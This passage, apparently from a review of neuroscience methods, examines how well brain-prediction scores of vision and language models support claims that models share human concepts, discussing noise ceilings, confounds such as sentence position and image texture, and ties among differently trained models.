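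Noise-ceiling estimates can also be too high, which makes models look worse than they are. If two trials share noise, for instance because the scanner drifts slowly during a session, the estimate counts that noise as signal. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues found that ignoring variation between scanner runs also inflates the estimate.

When the ceiling estimate is only a lower bound, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the corrected score, capped at 1. If the ceiling of 0.816 in the earlier example were a lower bound, the model's score would lie between 0.60 and 0.735. For a raw score of 0.30 and an estimated ceiling of 0.30, the interval would run from 0.30 to 1, whereas the usual report would be 100 percent.

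### Comparing a model with another brain

The reliability of one person's responses limits how well any model can predict them. A brain-to-brain score measures how well another person's brain predicts the same responses, using that person's voxels in place of the AI model's features.

The two measures can lead to different conclusions. If the noise-free responses of two people correlate at 0.8 after the best mapping, a model with a corrected score of 0.735 explains 54 percent of the explainable variance in one person's responses, which suggests that much is missing. But the model also reaches 92 percent of the brain-to-brain score, so it predicts that person's responses almost as well as another person's brain does.

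The brain-to-brain score is often the fairer comparison for questions about shared concepts. People who share a concept needn't have identical brain responses, so a model shouldn't have to predict one person's peculiarities to count as sharing the concept. Maier and colleagues similarly write that if the aim is to test whether a model is brain-like, only the signals that most people share should count, which would lower the ceiling.

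Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, apply the same reasoning to the choice of mapping. One person's neocortex can have up to twice as many neurons as another's, so pairing neurons one to one would probably fail even between two people. They propose using the strictest kind of mapping that still works between brains, and fitting it both from model to brain and from brain to model.

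A model can exceed a brain-to-brain score because another person's scan is a noisy predictor, while a model's activations usually contain no measurement noise. The score is therefore not an upper limit, unlike a true noise ceiling. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts* reports that predictions from TRIBE v2, Meta's successor to the model described above, correlated more strongly with a group's average response than most individual scans did. In the earlier example, a single trial would correlate with the noise-free signal at only 0.632. A model with a corrected score of 0.735 would exceed that while leaving 46 percent of the signal's variance unexplained.

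The choice of benchmark also affected the conclusion in *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (2025). The model scored above a simple split-half ceiling in most brain areas, which suggests that the ceiling was too low. A second model, which predicted each person's brain activity from that of three others, outperformed the first across the brain. By that standard, the first model left a good deal unexplained, especially in the dorsal attention network.

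### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose using the brain-to-brain score as a pass mark. A machine passes Alan Turing's 1950 test if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from a person's. Feather and colleagues also require that a model's internal activity differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's does from another's. A model of a whole organism has to meet both requirements, but researchers can test a model of a single brain area on internal activity alone.

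The test compares two sets of distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{organism}} = \{M(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{M(X_m, X_i)\}$$

Here $X_i$ holds the responses of person or animal i, $X_m$ holds the model's activations for the same stimuli, and M is the researcher's chosen measure. With linear predictivity, M would include fitting a regression. The researcher then compares the two sets using a test that assumes no particular distribution, such as a rank-sum or permutation test. The model passes if the difference isn't significant and a summary, such as the difference in medians, doesn't show that the model is systematically further from the brains than the brains are from each other.

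Feather and colleagues also correct both sets of scores for noise. They multiply the reliability of the target brain's responses by the reliability of predictions from mappings fitted to separate halves of the trials, then divide each score by the square root of that product. Without this correction, noise in the predicting brain's responses would lower the score a model needs to pass.

Some familiar benchmarks are nearly saturated. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90 percent of the consistency between animals on a classic set of recordings from macaque IT cortex, the visual area that Yamins and colleagues modelled. They give similar figures for human fMRI responses to natural images and for mouse visual cortex. In the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys, however, the best models fall far below the consistency between animals. Feather and colleagues also report gaps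 for hearing, language and physical understanding. The near-complete scores come mostly from vision and, in rodents, from an area involved in navigation, so they offer little support for claims about concepts in general.

A pass depends heavily on the amount of data, because the test counts a failure to find a difference as success. Suppose a study has two monkeys. Predicting each from the other gives two brain-to-brain distances, and predicting each from the model gives two more. There are six ways to assign two of these four values to the model and two to the monkeys, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, even if both of the model's distances are far larger than the monkeys'. The p-value can't fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, so only the informal comparison of medians could fail the model. A stricter test would set in advance the largest gap that still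 counts as a match, and pass the model only if the data rule out a larger one.

The pass mark also depends on the quality of the recordings. With few neurons or few stimuli, one animal's responses predict another's poorly, and many models can match that score. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that the measured consistency is a lower bound on the true consistency. They cite work on mouse visual cortex in which extrapolated consistency approached 1 as the number of recorded neurons grew. They see this as a limitation of the datasets and recommend collecting more data once models pass. A model can also beat the brain-to-brain score by resembling an average brain more closely than any individual does, much as the average of many guesses is often better than a typical guess.

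The choice of measure also matters, because each measure is a separate test. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) found that the best vision models matched or passed brain-to-brain scores on linear predictivity, but found no similar saturation with RSA.

### The same models on two sets of pictures

Even an accurate ceiling applies only to the stimuli in the experiment. Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, compared two kinds of network with the same architecture. They trained one kind without labels to recognise different crops and recolourings of the same image, and the other to sort images into categories. They tested both on fMRI responses to two sets of pictures. One set showed eight items, some animate and some inanimate, at five orientations each, and the other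 showed 72 everyday inanimate objects.

The measure combined an encoding model with RSA. Konkle and Alvarez fitted weights for each voxel, predicted responses to new items, and compared the distances between the predicted patterns with those between the measured patterns. The table gives the percentage of explainable variance that each kind of network accounted for.

| Brain region | Eight items, no labels | Eight items, category labels | 72 objects, no labels | 72 objects, category labels |
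|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual areas | 88 | 82 | 74 | 65 |
| Posterior occipito-temporal cortex | 84 | 91 | 47 | 41 |
| Anterior occipito-temporal cortex | 94 | 87 | 32 | 28 |

In the anterior region, the furthest of the three from the eye's input, the networks trained without labels fell from 94 percent on the eight items to 32 percent on the 72 objects. Responses to the 72 objects were less reliable there, with a ceiling of 0.60 compared with 0.89 for the eight items, but the percentages already allow for that. Konkle and Alvarez concluded that the choice of stimuli dramatically affects whether a model appears fully brain-like. These networks are small by current standards, and newer ones might do better on the 72 objects, but the effect of the stimuli doesn't depend on network size.

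Suppose a region's signal has two components, one for whether an object is alive and one for its detailed shape. Across a mixture of animals and tools, the first has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, so a model that captures only the first explains 90 percent of the signal's variance. If the experiment shows only tools, the first component no longer varies and the same model explains none of the variance.

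The ceiling also changes with the stimuli. In *AVID*, people listened to descriptions and imagined the scenes. Responses in several brain regions were more reliable for stimuli that people imagined more vividly. Researchers who keep only the most reliable stimuli or voxels may therefore change the kind of content their score covers.

If a model had scored 100 percent in the anterior region for the eight items, and the ceiling was accurate, no reliable signal would remain in those data for a better model to explain by that measure. The region could still distinguish a cup from a bowl in ways that the eight items don't reveal, or in patterns across neurons that a voxel averages away.

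The ceiling also doesn't separate concepts from anything else that recurs with the stimulus. Maier and colleagues point out that if a scene in a film changes viewers' heart rates or draws their gaze to the same place each time, the effects on the scan count as signal. A model could come closer to the ceiling by predicting those effects.

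## Whether the predicted signal is about concepts

Properties of the pictures can raise a score without reflecting concepts, just as a viewer's heart rate or gaze can. Suppose a voxel codes animacy, responding strongly to living things and weakly to objects, while a model's features measure only how curved the outlines in a picture are. Animals tend to have curvier outlines than tools and furniture, and across the images in this experiment the two properties correlate at 0.9. If both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the best prediction of the voxel's signal a from curviness c is

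$$\hat{a} = 0.9\,c$$

The model's prediction correlates with the signal at 0.9, so it reaches 0.9 of the noise ceiling and explains 81 percent of the explainable variance. Yet the model would predict the same values for a cat and an equally curvy cushion.

Testing on held-out images from the same collection doesn't reveal the problem, because curviness and animacy have the same correlation in those images. To reveal it, the researchers would have to change the collection, for example by adding round objects such as balls and angular animals such as crabs until the correlation is zero. The model's predictions would then be uncorrelated with the voxel's signal. The old weights would still predict 0.9c, so the average squared error would be 1 + 0.81 and R squared would be −0.81, which is worse than a constant guess.

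Researchers call a property like curviness a confound, because it varies with the property of interest and can produce the same score. The argument's second premise, that the predicted brain signal is about concepts, is justified only if no confound explains the score.

Although animacy is linked to shape, some stimuli can change in apparent animacy while their shape stays the same. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, used visual anagrams, images that people interpret differently when they are turned. Suppose an image looks like an animal in one orientation and an object in the other. Turning the image doesn't change how curved its lines are, so a model that measured only curviness would predict the same response to both orientations, while a voxel that codes animacy would respond differently to each.

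### Dividing up the explained variance

Most researchers work with stimuli that someone else chose, so they try to separate the properties statistically. In variance partitioning, they fit one encoding model with feature set A, another with feature set B, and a third with both. The three R squared values give the part of the response that each set explains alone and the part that they explain in common:

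$$\text{unique}(A) = R^2_{AB} - R^2_B \qquad \text{unique}(B) = R^2_{AB} - R^2_A$$

$$\text{shared} = R^2_A + R^2_B - R^2_{AB}$$

Without noise, curviness explains 81 percent of the animacy voxel's variance, and animacy labels explain all of it. A researcher who included both would therefore find that they share 81 percent, that the labels uniquely explain the other 19 percent, and that curviness explains nothing beyond what the labels explain.

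The shared part is harder to interpret. If another voxel responds to the sum of animacy and curviness, each property alone explains 95 percent of the voxel's variance, and together they explain all of it. Each property's unique part is only 5 percent and the shared part is 90 percent, although both properties contribute equally. No calculation on these images can determine which property the shared 90 percent belongs to. If the two properties were uncorrelated across the images, each would explain 50 percent and there would be no shared part.

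Variance partitioning also accounts only for the confounds a researcher includes. If nobody measures curviness, its contribution still counts toward the model's score.

When one feature set is much larger than the other, ridge regression can make poor use of the smaller one because it applies the same penalty to every weight. This can happen when five simple features are fitted alongside 1,600 activations from a language model. Researchers can avoid this with banded ridge regression, which gives each feature set its own penalty. Even then, the combined model sometimes predicts new data worse than a model fitted to one feature set alone, because the extra features let it fit more noise.

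Hadidi and colleagues used banded ridge regression and reduced the partition to one number, the percentage of a language model's explained variance that a set of simple features M also explains:

$$\Omega = \left[1 - \max\!\left(\frac{R^2_{M+\text{LLM}} - R^2_M}{R^2_{\text{LLM}}},\, 0\right)\right] \times 100\%$$

If the language model alone has an R squared of 0.10, the simple features 0.09 and both together 0.105, then the language model adds 0.015 to the simple features, and Ω is 1 − 0.015/0.10, or 85 percent. When the combined model did worse than the language model alone, Hadidi and colleagues used the language model's score instead, because overfitting would otherwise have made the simple features seem to account for more than they do.

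### A baseline with no words in it

Hadidi and colleagues applied this method to the three datasets in which Schrimpf and colleagues had found that GPT2-xl predicts brain activity best. In the passage data, ten people in an fMRI scanner read passages of three or four sentences, one sentence at a time. In the sentence data, five people with implanted electrodes read 52 eight-word sentences. In the story data, five people listened to eight stories. Schrimpf and colleagues had used shuffled splits, which can put sentences from the same passage in both the training and test sets.

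To find out how much this matters, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that encodes only how close sentences are in time. Each sentence starts with its own feature, which is 1 for that sentence and 0 for every other. A blur then spreads the value to neighbouring sentences in the same passage, so the second sentence of a passage might have the values 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 on that passage's four features, and 0 on all other passages' features. The baseline would be the same if the passages were on other topics or in another language.

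With shuffled splits and the original fitting method, this baseline predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-xl or better on all three datasets. If the first and third sentences of a passage are in the training set, the regression can learn how the brain responded around that time and use this to predict the response to the second. GPT2-xl benefits in the same way, because its activations for a sentence depend on the sentences before it. The baseline accounted for over 80 percent of the variance that GPT2-xl explained in the passage data, over 50 percent in the sentence data and nearly 100 percent in the story data.

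With contiguous splits, which hold out whole passages, sentences or stories, the baseline necessarily scored zero because its features for a held-out passage never occur in training. GPT2-xl's scores also fell, but stayed significantly above the baseline's.

Some of what the baseline predicts may still concern language. Sentences from the same passage share a topic and are also close in time, and Hadidi and colleagues say that these datasets can't separate the two. But a score that the baseline can reach without any information about words is poor evidence that a model shares concepts with the reader.

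The choice of split also changed which layers looked most brain-like. In the passage data, the early and late layers of GPT2-xl did best with shuffled splits, while the middle layers did best with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined word activations within a sentence. The story data showed a similar reversal for two of the three ways of combining activations, but the sentence data did not. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), the team's preliminary version of this work, found correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments that make up the passage data. A study that used shuffled splits and reported only the best layer could therefore have picked one of the worst layers for predicting new passages.

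### Position, word rate and word vectors

Contiguous splits remove the advantage of closeness in time, but they leave other confounds. Brain activity can depend on a sentence's position in a passage and its word count. For the passage data, Hadidi and colleagues described each sentence with five numbers, four for its position and one for its word count. They built similar features for the other datasets, including a signal that rises over the course of each sentence or at the start of each story.

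These features accounted for more than 98 percent of what an untrained GPT2-xl explained in each dataset. Adding the untrained model's activations to them didn't significantly improve the prediction for any voxel, electrode or region. These results weaken the argument that the transformer architecture is itself brain-like, which was based on the surprisingly good scores of untrained models.

Feghhi and colleagues explain how random weights can carry information about a sentence's position and length. GPT2-xl adds a list of numbers to each word according to its position in the text. Before training, these numbers are random, but each position always gets the same ones, so sentences at the same position in different passages get similar activations. A function in the first layer also turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so when the researchers add up the activations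 of all the words in a sentence, longer sentences get larger totals.

Position and word rate also accounted for over 80 percent of the variance explained by the trained GPT2-xl in the sentence data and nearly 100 percent in the story data. In the passage data, Hadidi and colleagues added GloVe, which represents each word with the same list of numbers in every context, and the combination accounted for over 85 percent. Adding GPT2-xl to these simple features significantly improved prediction in about 3.4 percent of voxels, 4.7 percent of electrodes and none of the regions in the story data. The main results held for three other language models, including one from the Llama family.

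GloVe derives its word vectors from which words occur near each other, so "dog" and "wolf" have similar vectors, and a brain signal that these vectors explain could well concern word meaning. If GloVe explains what GPT2-xl predicts, that counts against the idea that GPT2-xl's processing of context resembles the brain's, but not against a shared representation of word meaning. Position and word rate challenge the second premise more directly. They accounted for about 55 percent of what GloVe explained in the passage data, and GloVe significantly improved on them in only 7.6 percent of voxels.

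Even position may carry information about meaning. In the sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and the original study linked this rise to readers building up the sentence's meaning. A position signal would predict the rise even if the brain did not represent position. Hadidi and colleagues write that it is unclear whether position predicts the passage and sentence data because the brain represents position, because the linguistic content changes with position, or both. This is the same problem as the shared 90 percent, and it limits their critique as much as the claims they criticise.

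### What survived the re-analysis

Contextual models still predicted brain activity better than static word vectors on all three datasets. On the passage data, GPT2-xl also scored significantly higher than the combination of GloVe, position and word rate under two of the three ways of combining its activations. But contextual models, unlike static vectors, carry information about position, so some of their advantage could come from position. Position and word rate alone rivalled the contextual models on the sentence data and outperformed them on the story data.

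The link between brain scores and skill at predicting the next word was significant on these datasets only when the comparison included static word vectors, which do poorly on both. Among contextual models, those that predicted the next word better did not reliably have higher brain scores.

Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three datasets, which are small and consist of short passages, isolated sentences and stories with deliberately unusual grammar. Studies with longer, more natural stories often do find that models that predict the next word better have higher brain scores. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets, only one used shuffled splits. They also point out that a large model can overfit a small dataset more easily than a handful of simple features can, which could make GPT2-xl look worse than it is. GPT2-xl explained almost none of the variance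 in the story data, so any percentage of that explained variance is unstable, and the figure of nearly 100 percent for the stories is weak evidence.

They analysed only regions that respond to language, where position and word rate may predict responses unusually well. Like Schrimpf and colleagues, they chose the best layer using the test data, though choosing it on separate data gave nearly identical results. Their critique shows most convincingly that a high score on these benchmarks doesn't identify what a model is predicting, but it doesn't establish that language models predict only confounds everywhere.

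### Models trained on proteins

If position, length or number of features explained most brain scores, a model trained on something other than language should also do fairly well. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested this with three transformers trained on protein sequences. They had learned to fill in missing amino acids, much as many language models learn to fill in missing words. Parra ran the sentences from one of the two passage experiments through each model and fitted a ridge regression to the brain responses.

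The protein models scored 0.03 or less as a fraction of the noise ceiling, while the models trained on text scored between 0.23 and 0.65. This is good evidence that a large transformer doesn't automatically predict the language regions of the brain, and that training on text contributed to the scores.

The comparison between text and protein models is weaker evidence about concepts. A model trained on text learns which words are common and which tend to go together, as well as what they mean, and any of these could raise its score above a protein model's. The protein models may also have had trouble reading the sentences, because their vocabularies consist mainly of amino acids. Parra doesn't explain how these models split up English text. If different English words became similar input, the models would have scored badly whatever they had learned. It is also unclear whether the test sentences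 came from passages in the training set.

Parra found that removing a language model's position information lowered its brain score by up to 0.4, and reads this as a sign that sentence structure matters to the match between model and brain. But a model that has learned to rely on position information may stop working properly without it, so the drop could reflect general damage to the model, or the loss of the simple position signals that Hadidi and colleagues identified.

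### Scores that follow the training language

Comparing two language models trained mostly on different languages avoids the difficulty with protein models, since both can process text. In *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used brain recordings from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They compared LLaMA-2-7B, trained on about 90 percent English text, with Baichuan2-7B, which has the same architecture and size but was trained on about 55 percent Chinese text. They always held out a complete ten-minute run for testing. The table gives the correlations as fractions of the noise ceiling and includes a multilingual model for comparison.

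| Model | Main training language | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | English | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Chinese | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R Large | Many languages | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

A different institution scanned the listeners in each language, so scanner differences could raise or lower every score for a language. But those differences can't easily explain why the two models' ranking changes between languages. Neither can position or word rate, because the timing of the words is the same for both models. The result therefore supports the view that these scores depend on what a model has learned about a particular language.

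Whether that knowledge is conceptual remains open. If the scores reflected only concepts that speakers of all languages share, and both models had those concepts, the training language should make little difference. But LLaMA-2 may handle Chinese too poorly to activate the right concepts for a Chinese sentence. It would then score badly on Chinese listeners even if the regression picked up only concepts. The same scores would result if the regression picked up grammar or familiar word combinations.

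Guo and colleagues compared brain regions to look for a difference between grammar and word meaning. As the grammatical distance between languages grew, scores fell 2.3 times as steeply in a frontal region associated with syntax as in a temporal region associated with word meaning. This would be expected if the models shared word meanings with the listeners more widely than grammar. But three languages give at most three distances to compare, and Guo and colleagues treat the effect of grammatical distance as a hypothesis to test on ten or more languages.

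### Stable word meanings or shared computation

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed the same recordings in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, but asked whether brain scores reflect similar processing or just similar content. If a transformer and the brain built up meaning through similar stages, early layers should best predict regions that process speech sounds, and later layers should best predict regions that combine information over whole stories. If the scores came mainly from word meanings that the model retains across its layers, the choice of layer should matter little.

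The researchers divided the brain into 416 regions and predicted each from every layer of multilingual BERT, an older language model. For most pairs of layers, prediction scores differed significantly in only a small share of the regions. The regions better predicted by later layers formed no consistent pattern across the three languages. The model's activations changed steadily from layer to layer, as measured by CKA, so the similar scores weren't due to identical features. The regression apparently relied on information the layers had in common.

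Static word vectors also did at least as well as multilingual BERT in all three languages. But context did contribute something. Yang and colleagues compared the model's final layer with its context-free input for the English listeners, and the final layer explained unique variance in 46 regions while the input explained none. They conclude that the scores fit better with a stable representational structure that both systems preserve than with similar computations. Word meaning is the obvious candidate for that structure, but they don't isolate it.

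Several features of the study make a contribution from context harder to detect. The model received one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, while a listener who remembers the whole story has far more context. *The Little Prince* also has simple sentences and a mostly linear plot.

The scores were very low. The highest average correlation in any large brain network was 0.038, which is less than 0.2 percent of the variance. Guo and colleagues reported 0.172 for the same model and the same English recordings. They averaged over voxels in language regions, while Yang and colleagues averaged over much larger areas, but this may not explain the whole difference.

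In all three languages, the best-predicted region was the primary auditory cortex, the first part of the cortex to process sound. This also makes a conceptual interpretation harder to support. The features came from text, but the researchers timed each word's features to when the listener heard it, so fast speech would produce larger values than a pause. This timing probably helped predict activity in the auditory cortex. Yang and colleagues did not include a separate control for word rate, so some of their scores in other regions may also come from word timing.

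### An audit in which every match failed

The most negative result comes from *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), which introduced a set of tests called L-PACT. A match between a model and the brain counts as alignment only if it passes all of them. The model's features must predict new brain data better than simple nuisance features do, and better than the best of several control feature sets, such as random features with the same number of dimensions, or the model's own features shifted in time or computed from shuffled words. The model must also reproduce how brain regions relate to each other, and removing a particular kind of information from its features must specifically harm the prediction of matching brain signals. Finally, the match must be large enough relative to the consistency between brain recordings.

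Jia applied these tests to six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and three sets of brain recordings. All 146 final comparisons failed, and in every case a control did at least as well as the model.

This is not strong evidence that brain scores come from confounds, because the models predicted very little to begin with. Only 35 of 414 raw prediction scores were positive. A negative correlation on held-out data usually means that the regression found nothing that generalizes, so in most cases there was no successful prediction for a confound to explain. The model beat the nuisance features in 196 cases, but in at least 161 of those its own score was zero or below, so beating them did not indicate a match with the brain.

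Jia also checked whether the tests could detect a real signal. The tests detected a known signal added to artificial data, and simpler checks found responses to word onsets and to the loudness of speech in the recordings. In the test of relations between regions, brain recordings used in place of the language model passed in one dataset and failed in another, so a language model's failure in the second dataset tells us little. Of the 146 final comparisons, 134 came from a single dataset of magnetic fields measured outside the head.

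The audit therefore shows more about how to test a claim of alignment than about how most language models would fare. Jia limits the conclusion to the models and data analyzed and acknowledges that strict controls can absorb variance that is due to language. For instance, a control that shuffles the words of a story still contains most of their meanings. If it predicts brain activity as well as the original features do, the score may not depend on word order, but it could still depend on word meaning.

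### Backgrounds in the monkey's visual cortex

Vision researchers can test for confounds more directly, because they can change one part of a picture and leave the rest alone. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) did this in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, using recordings from macaque IT cortex. The recordings are part of Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain and behavioural data. The monkeys had viewed objects from eight categories, each in various poses on randomly chosen backgrounds. Researchers often treat a good score on these data as a sign that a network recognises objects as primates do.

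Malhotra and Bowers fitted the regression in the usual way and then tested it on 168 pairs of images. In the control condition, the network received the picture the monkey had seen. In the swap condition, it received the same object in the same pose on a different background. The swap reduced the explained variance by more than half in all four networks they tested. It should have made little difference if the predictions depended on the object.

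Feather and colleagues reply that IT cortex does encode backgrounds, so an accurate model of it should predict responses to them. The design of the images supports this reply, because the original experimenters chose the backgrounds at random, so a background carried no information about the object. If the neurons had ignored backgrounds, swapping in a new random one would not, on average, have made the predictions worse. The drop shows that the neurons responded to the backgrounds and that the networks captured some of this response. Even a perfect copy of the monkey's IT cortex would do worse in the swap condition, because it would be responding to a different scene.

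The test is therefore poor evidence that the networks differ from IT cortex, but it is still a problem for the second premise. More than half of the variance that the networks explained depended on matching backgrounds, so most of the score did not measure shared object concepts. Malhotra and Bowers add that the variance still explained after the swap may not reflect object concepts either, since the two pictures still share the object's surface texture.

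### Texture without objects

Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, tested how well texture alone can account for deep networks' predictions of brain activity. They made two altered versions of each of 200 photographs of objects. One kept the photograph's local patterns but scrambled its layout so that no object was visible, and the other showed the object cut out from its background. They recorded EEG from 57 people who viewed the original photographs and both altered versions.

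Loke and colleagues then used five image networks to predict how similar people's EEG responses to different pictures would be. When people viewed the original photographs, features computed from the scrambled versions predicted their responses almost as well as features computed from the originals. The predictions were most accurate when people viewed the scrambled pictures. They conclude that the networks predict EEG largely because both the networks and people are sensitive to texture.

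*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) draws the same conclusion about human visual processing. It also notes that making networks better at recognising objects doesn't reliably make them better at predicting neural responses, which is hard to explain if the match comes from shared object recognition.

As with curviness in the animacy voxel example, a network that represented only texture could predict a voxel that codes animacy, because fur and feathers appear on animals and rarely on furniture. The results of Loke and colleagues don't rule this out, because their scrambled pictures keep the link between a texture and the kind of thing that has it. They show that a network can predict the EEG without the object's shape, but the brain may be using texture to recognise the object. EEG also combines activity from large areas of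 cortex, so a signal about objects from a smaller region could be hard to detect.

Researchers could separate animacy from texture by using pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a teapot covered in fur. A voxel that codes animacy should respond to the furry teapot as it does to other inanimate objects, while a network that relies on texture would predict a response closer to that for a cat.

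## Dissimilar models that score equally well

The third premise of the argument is that a model without human concepts would have scored lower. Researchers can test this by using the same brain data to score many models that differ in known ways. If two very different models get the same score, the score is no evidence for anything that only one of them has.

### Architecture, objective and training images

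Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, tested how well 224 vision models predict activity in visual brain regions, using both regression and representational similarity analysis. They ran controlled comparisons between models that differed in only one property. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted the activity almost equally well, as did models that learn from images alone and models that learn to match images with text. The images a model had learned from made the largest and most consistent difference.

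Many of the high-scoring models represented the images in clearly different ways. Conwell and colleagues suggest that the standard methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible to detect these differences.

An earlier workshop paper, *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (2021), also found that it mattered little whether a model lacked convolution. But it found that the training task clearly mattered, and that models trained to categorise images or to learn without labels predicted brain activity relatively well. The training objective can therefore affect the score, even if some quite different objectives lead to the same one.

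The third premise concerns models that can't distinguish concepts such as dogs and chairs. If a convolutional network and a transformer learned from the same photographs, both may be able to, so their equal scores don't refute the premise. A better test would use a model that could not have learned the concepts.

Raugel and colleagues trained three such models, all copies of one DINOv3 network, on 10 million images each: everyday photographs for the first, satellite images for the second and microscope images of cells for the third. A network trained only on images of fluorescent cells can't have learned what a dog looks like. Training improved the brain scores of all three, but the network trained on everyday photographs scored significantly higher than the other two, as expected from the premise.

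However, the advantage need not come from concepts, since it also appeared in V1, which responds to simple features such as edges. Everyday photographs have typical patterns of edges and contrast that satellite and microscope images may lack, and these patterns could also contribute to the advantage in later regions.

### Networks without a visual hierarchy

Many researchers treat a match between the order of a network's layers and the order of visual areas, as found in DINOv3, as a sign of similarity. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model needs this ordering to predict brain responses well. They trained networks directly on fMRI responses from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. One network used a single chain of layers to predict visual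 areas V1 to V4 together. Another had four separate branches, each of which learned to predict one area without input from the others.

The two networks predicted brain activity almost equally well. Neither was clearly more accurate in V1 to V3, but the branched network was more accurate for 68 percent of voxels in V4. The branched network also had more adjustable parameters, and neither design was clearly better when the researchers equalised their capacity.

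The networks worked differently internally. In the single chain, the unique contribution of the lower half of the layers fell from roughly 60 percent for V1 to roughly 30 percent for V4. In the branched network, it was about 75 percent for V1 to V3 and over 90 percent for V4, so its V4 predictions did not depend on deeper processing than its V1 predictions.

St-Yves and colleagues also tested whether each area's features build on those of the area before. If they do, features learned for V4 should also predict V1, but features learned for V1 should predict V4 poorly. On an index where 0 means none of this pattern and 1 means all of it, the single chain scored 0.9 and the branched network 0.3. Both networks still had another kind of hierarchy, in which later areas pooled information from larger parts of the image.

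The networks also predict opposite effects of damage. Deleting the V1 branch from the branched network would leave its predictions for V4 unchanged, whereas removing V1 from a brain would eliminate activity in V2 to V4. The branched network is therefore wrong as a model of how the areas are connected, and its brain score does not reflect this error.

Networks of this kind explained only 37 to 78 percent of the explainable variance, depending on the person and the area, so a more accurate model might still favour one design. But the outputs of the two networks were so highly correlated that any measure based on those outputs would barely have distinguished them.

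### Ties among 47 models

Höfling and colleagues looked for tied scores among 47 image and video models. Their brain data came from ten people who watched three-second video clips in an fMRI scanner. They fitted the regressions on 1,000 clips that each person saw three times and tested them on 102 others that each person saw ten times. They scored every model on 19 visual regions, using both linear predictivity and RSA, and chose each model's best layer on the training clips.

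The researchers estimated how much the top model's average score depended on which people happened to be in the study. They repeatedly drew ten people at random from the study's ten, allowing repeats, and averaged the model's score over each sample. They then found the range that contained 95 percent of these averages, and counted any model whose own average fell within it as "effectively equivalent" to the top model. Most regions had several equivalent models.

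This rule can count a model as equivalent to the top model even if it scores lower in every person. Suppose the top model's scores are evenly spread from 0.20 to 0.40 across the ten people. Its average is 0.30, and the range extends about 0.04 on either side. A model that scores 0.02 lower in each person would therefore count as equivalent. A test of the differences within each person would distinguish some of these tied models.

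The models that scored near the top had little in common. V-JEPA 2 learned from video by predicting the features of hidden parts. CLIP learned to match 400 million images with text, and VGGT learned to work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene from one or more views. The table gives each model's score as a fraction of the brain-to-brain score.

| Model | V1, linear | V1, RSA | V4, linear | V4, RSA |
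|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (large) | 1.10 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| VGGT | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

With linear predictivity, the best model matched or passed the brain-to-brain score in 13 of the 19 regions and reached 79 to 97 percent of it in the other six. With RSA, the highest-scoring version of V-JEPA 2 reached between 30 and 86 percent, depending on the region.

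In the fusiform face complex, a region associated with recognising faces, VGGT scored 1.01 and CLIP 1.02 on linear predictivity. CLIP learned from text that names things, while VGGT's training objective was about geometry, but nobody could tell from these scores which model had learned from words. VGGT may still have learned to distinguish faces from furniture, so the tie doesn't prove that a model without such concepts can score as high.

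Of the 47 models, 26 did consistently worse than all the rest. These networks shared one architecture and were trained on the same 4 million indoor scenes, but for different tasks. In the fusiform face complex, the one trained to classify objects explained 12 percent of the variance, and the one trained merely to reproduce its input explained 1 percent. The third premise therefore holds against some rivals, since a high score can rule out a network that only copies images, but it can't be used to choose between CLIP and VGGT.

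Such ties are less surprising when models explain little of the variance, because two models can explain the same amount in many different ways. In the posterior inferotemporal region, for example, CLIP and VGGT each explained 31 percent. Höfling and colleagues recommend considering a substantially higher reference, which predicts each person's responses from the average of the other nine people's.

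### A region's relations to other regions

Höfling and colleagues then added a test that looks beyond the region a model is supposed to match. V1 in one person resembles V1 in another, but it also resembles V2 to some degree and later regions less. A model of V1 should reproduce these relations as well. They call the list of scores an alignment pattern:

$$\alpha_r = \big[M(X_p^{\,r}, Y_t^{\,1}),\; M(X_p^{\,r}, Y_t^{\,2}),\; \ldots,\; M(X_p^{\,r}, Y_t^{\,N})\big]$$

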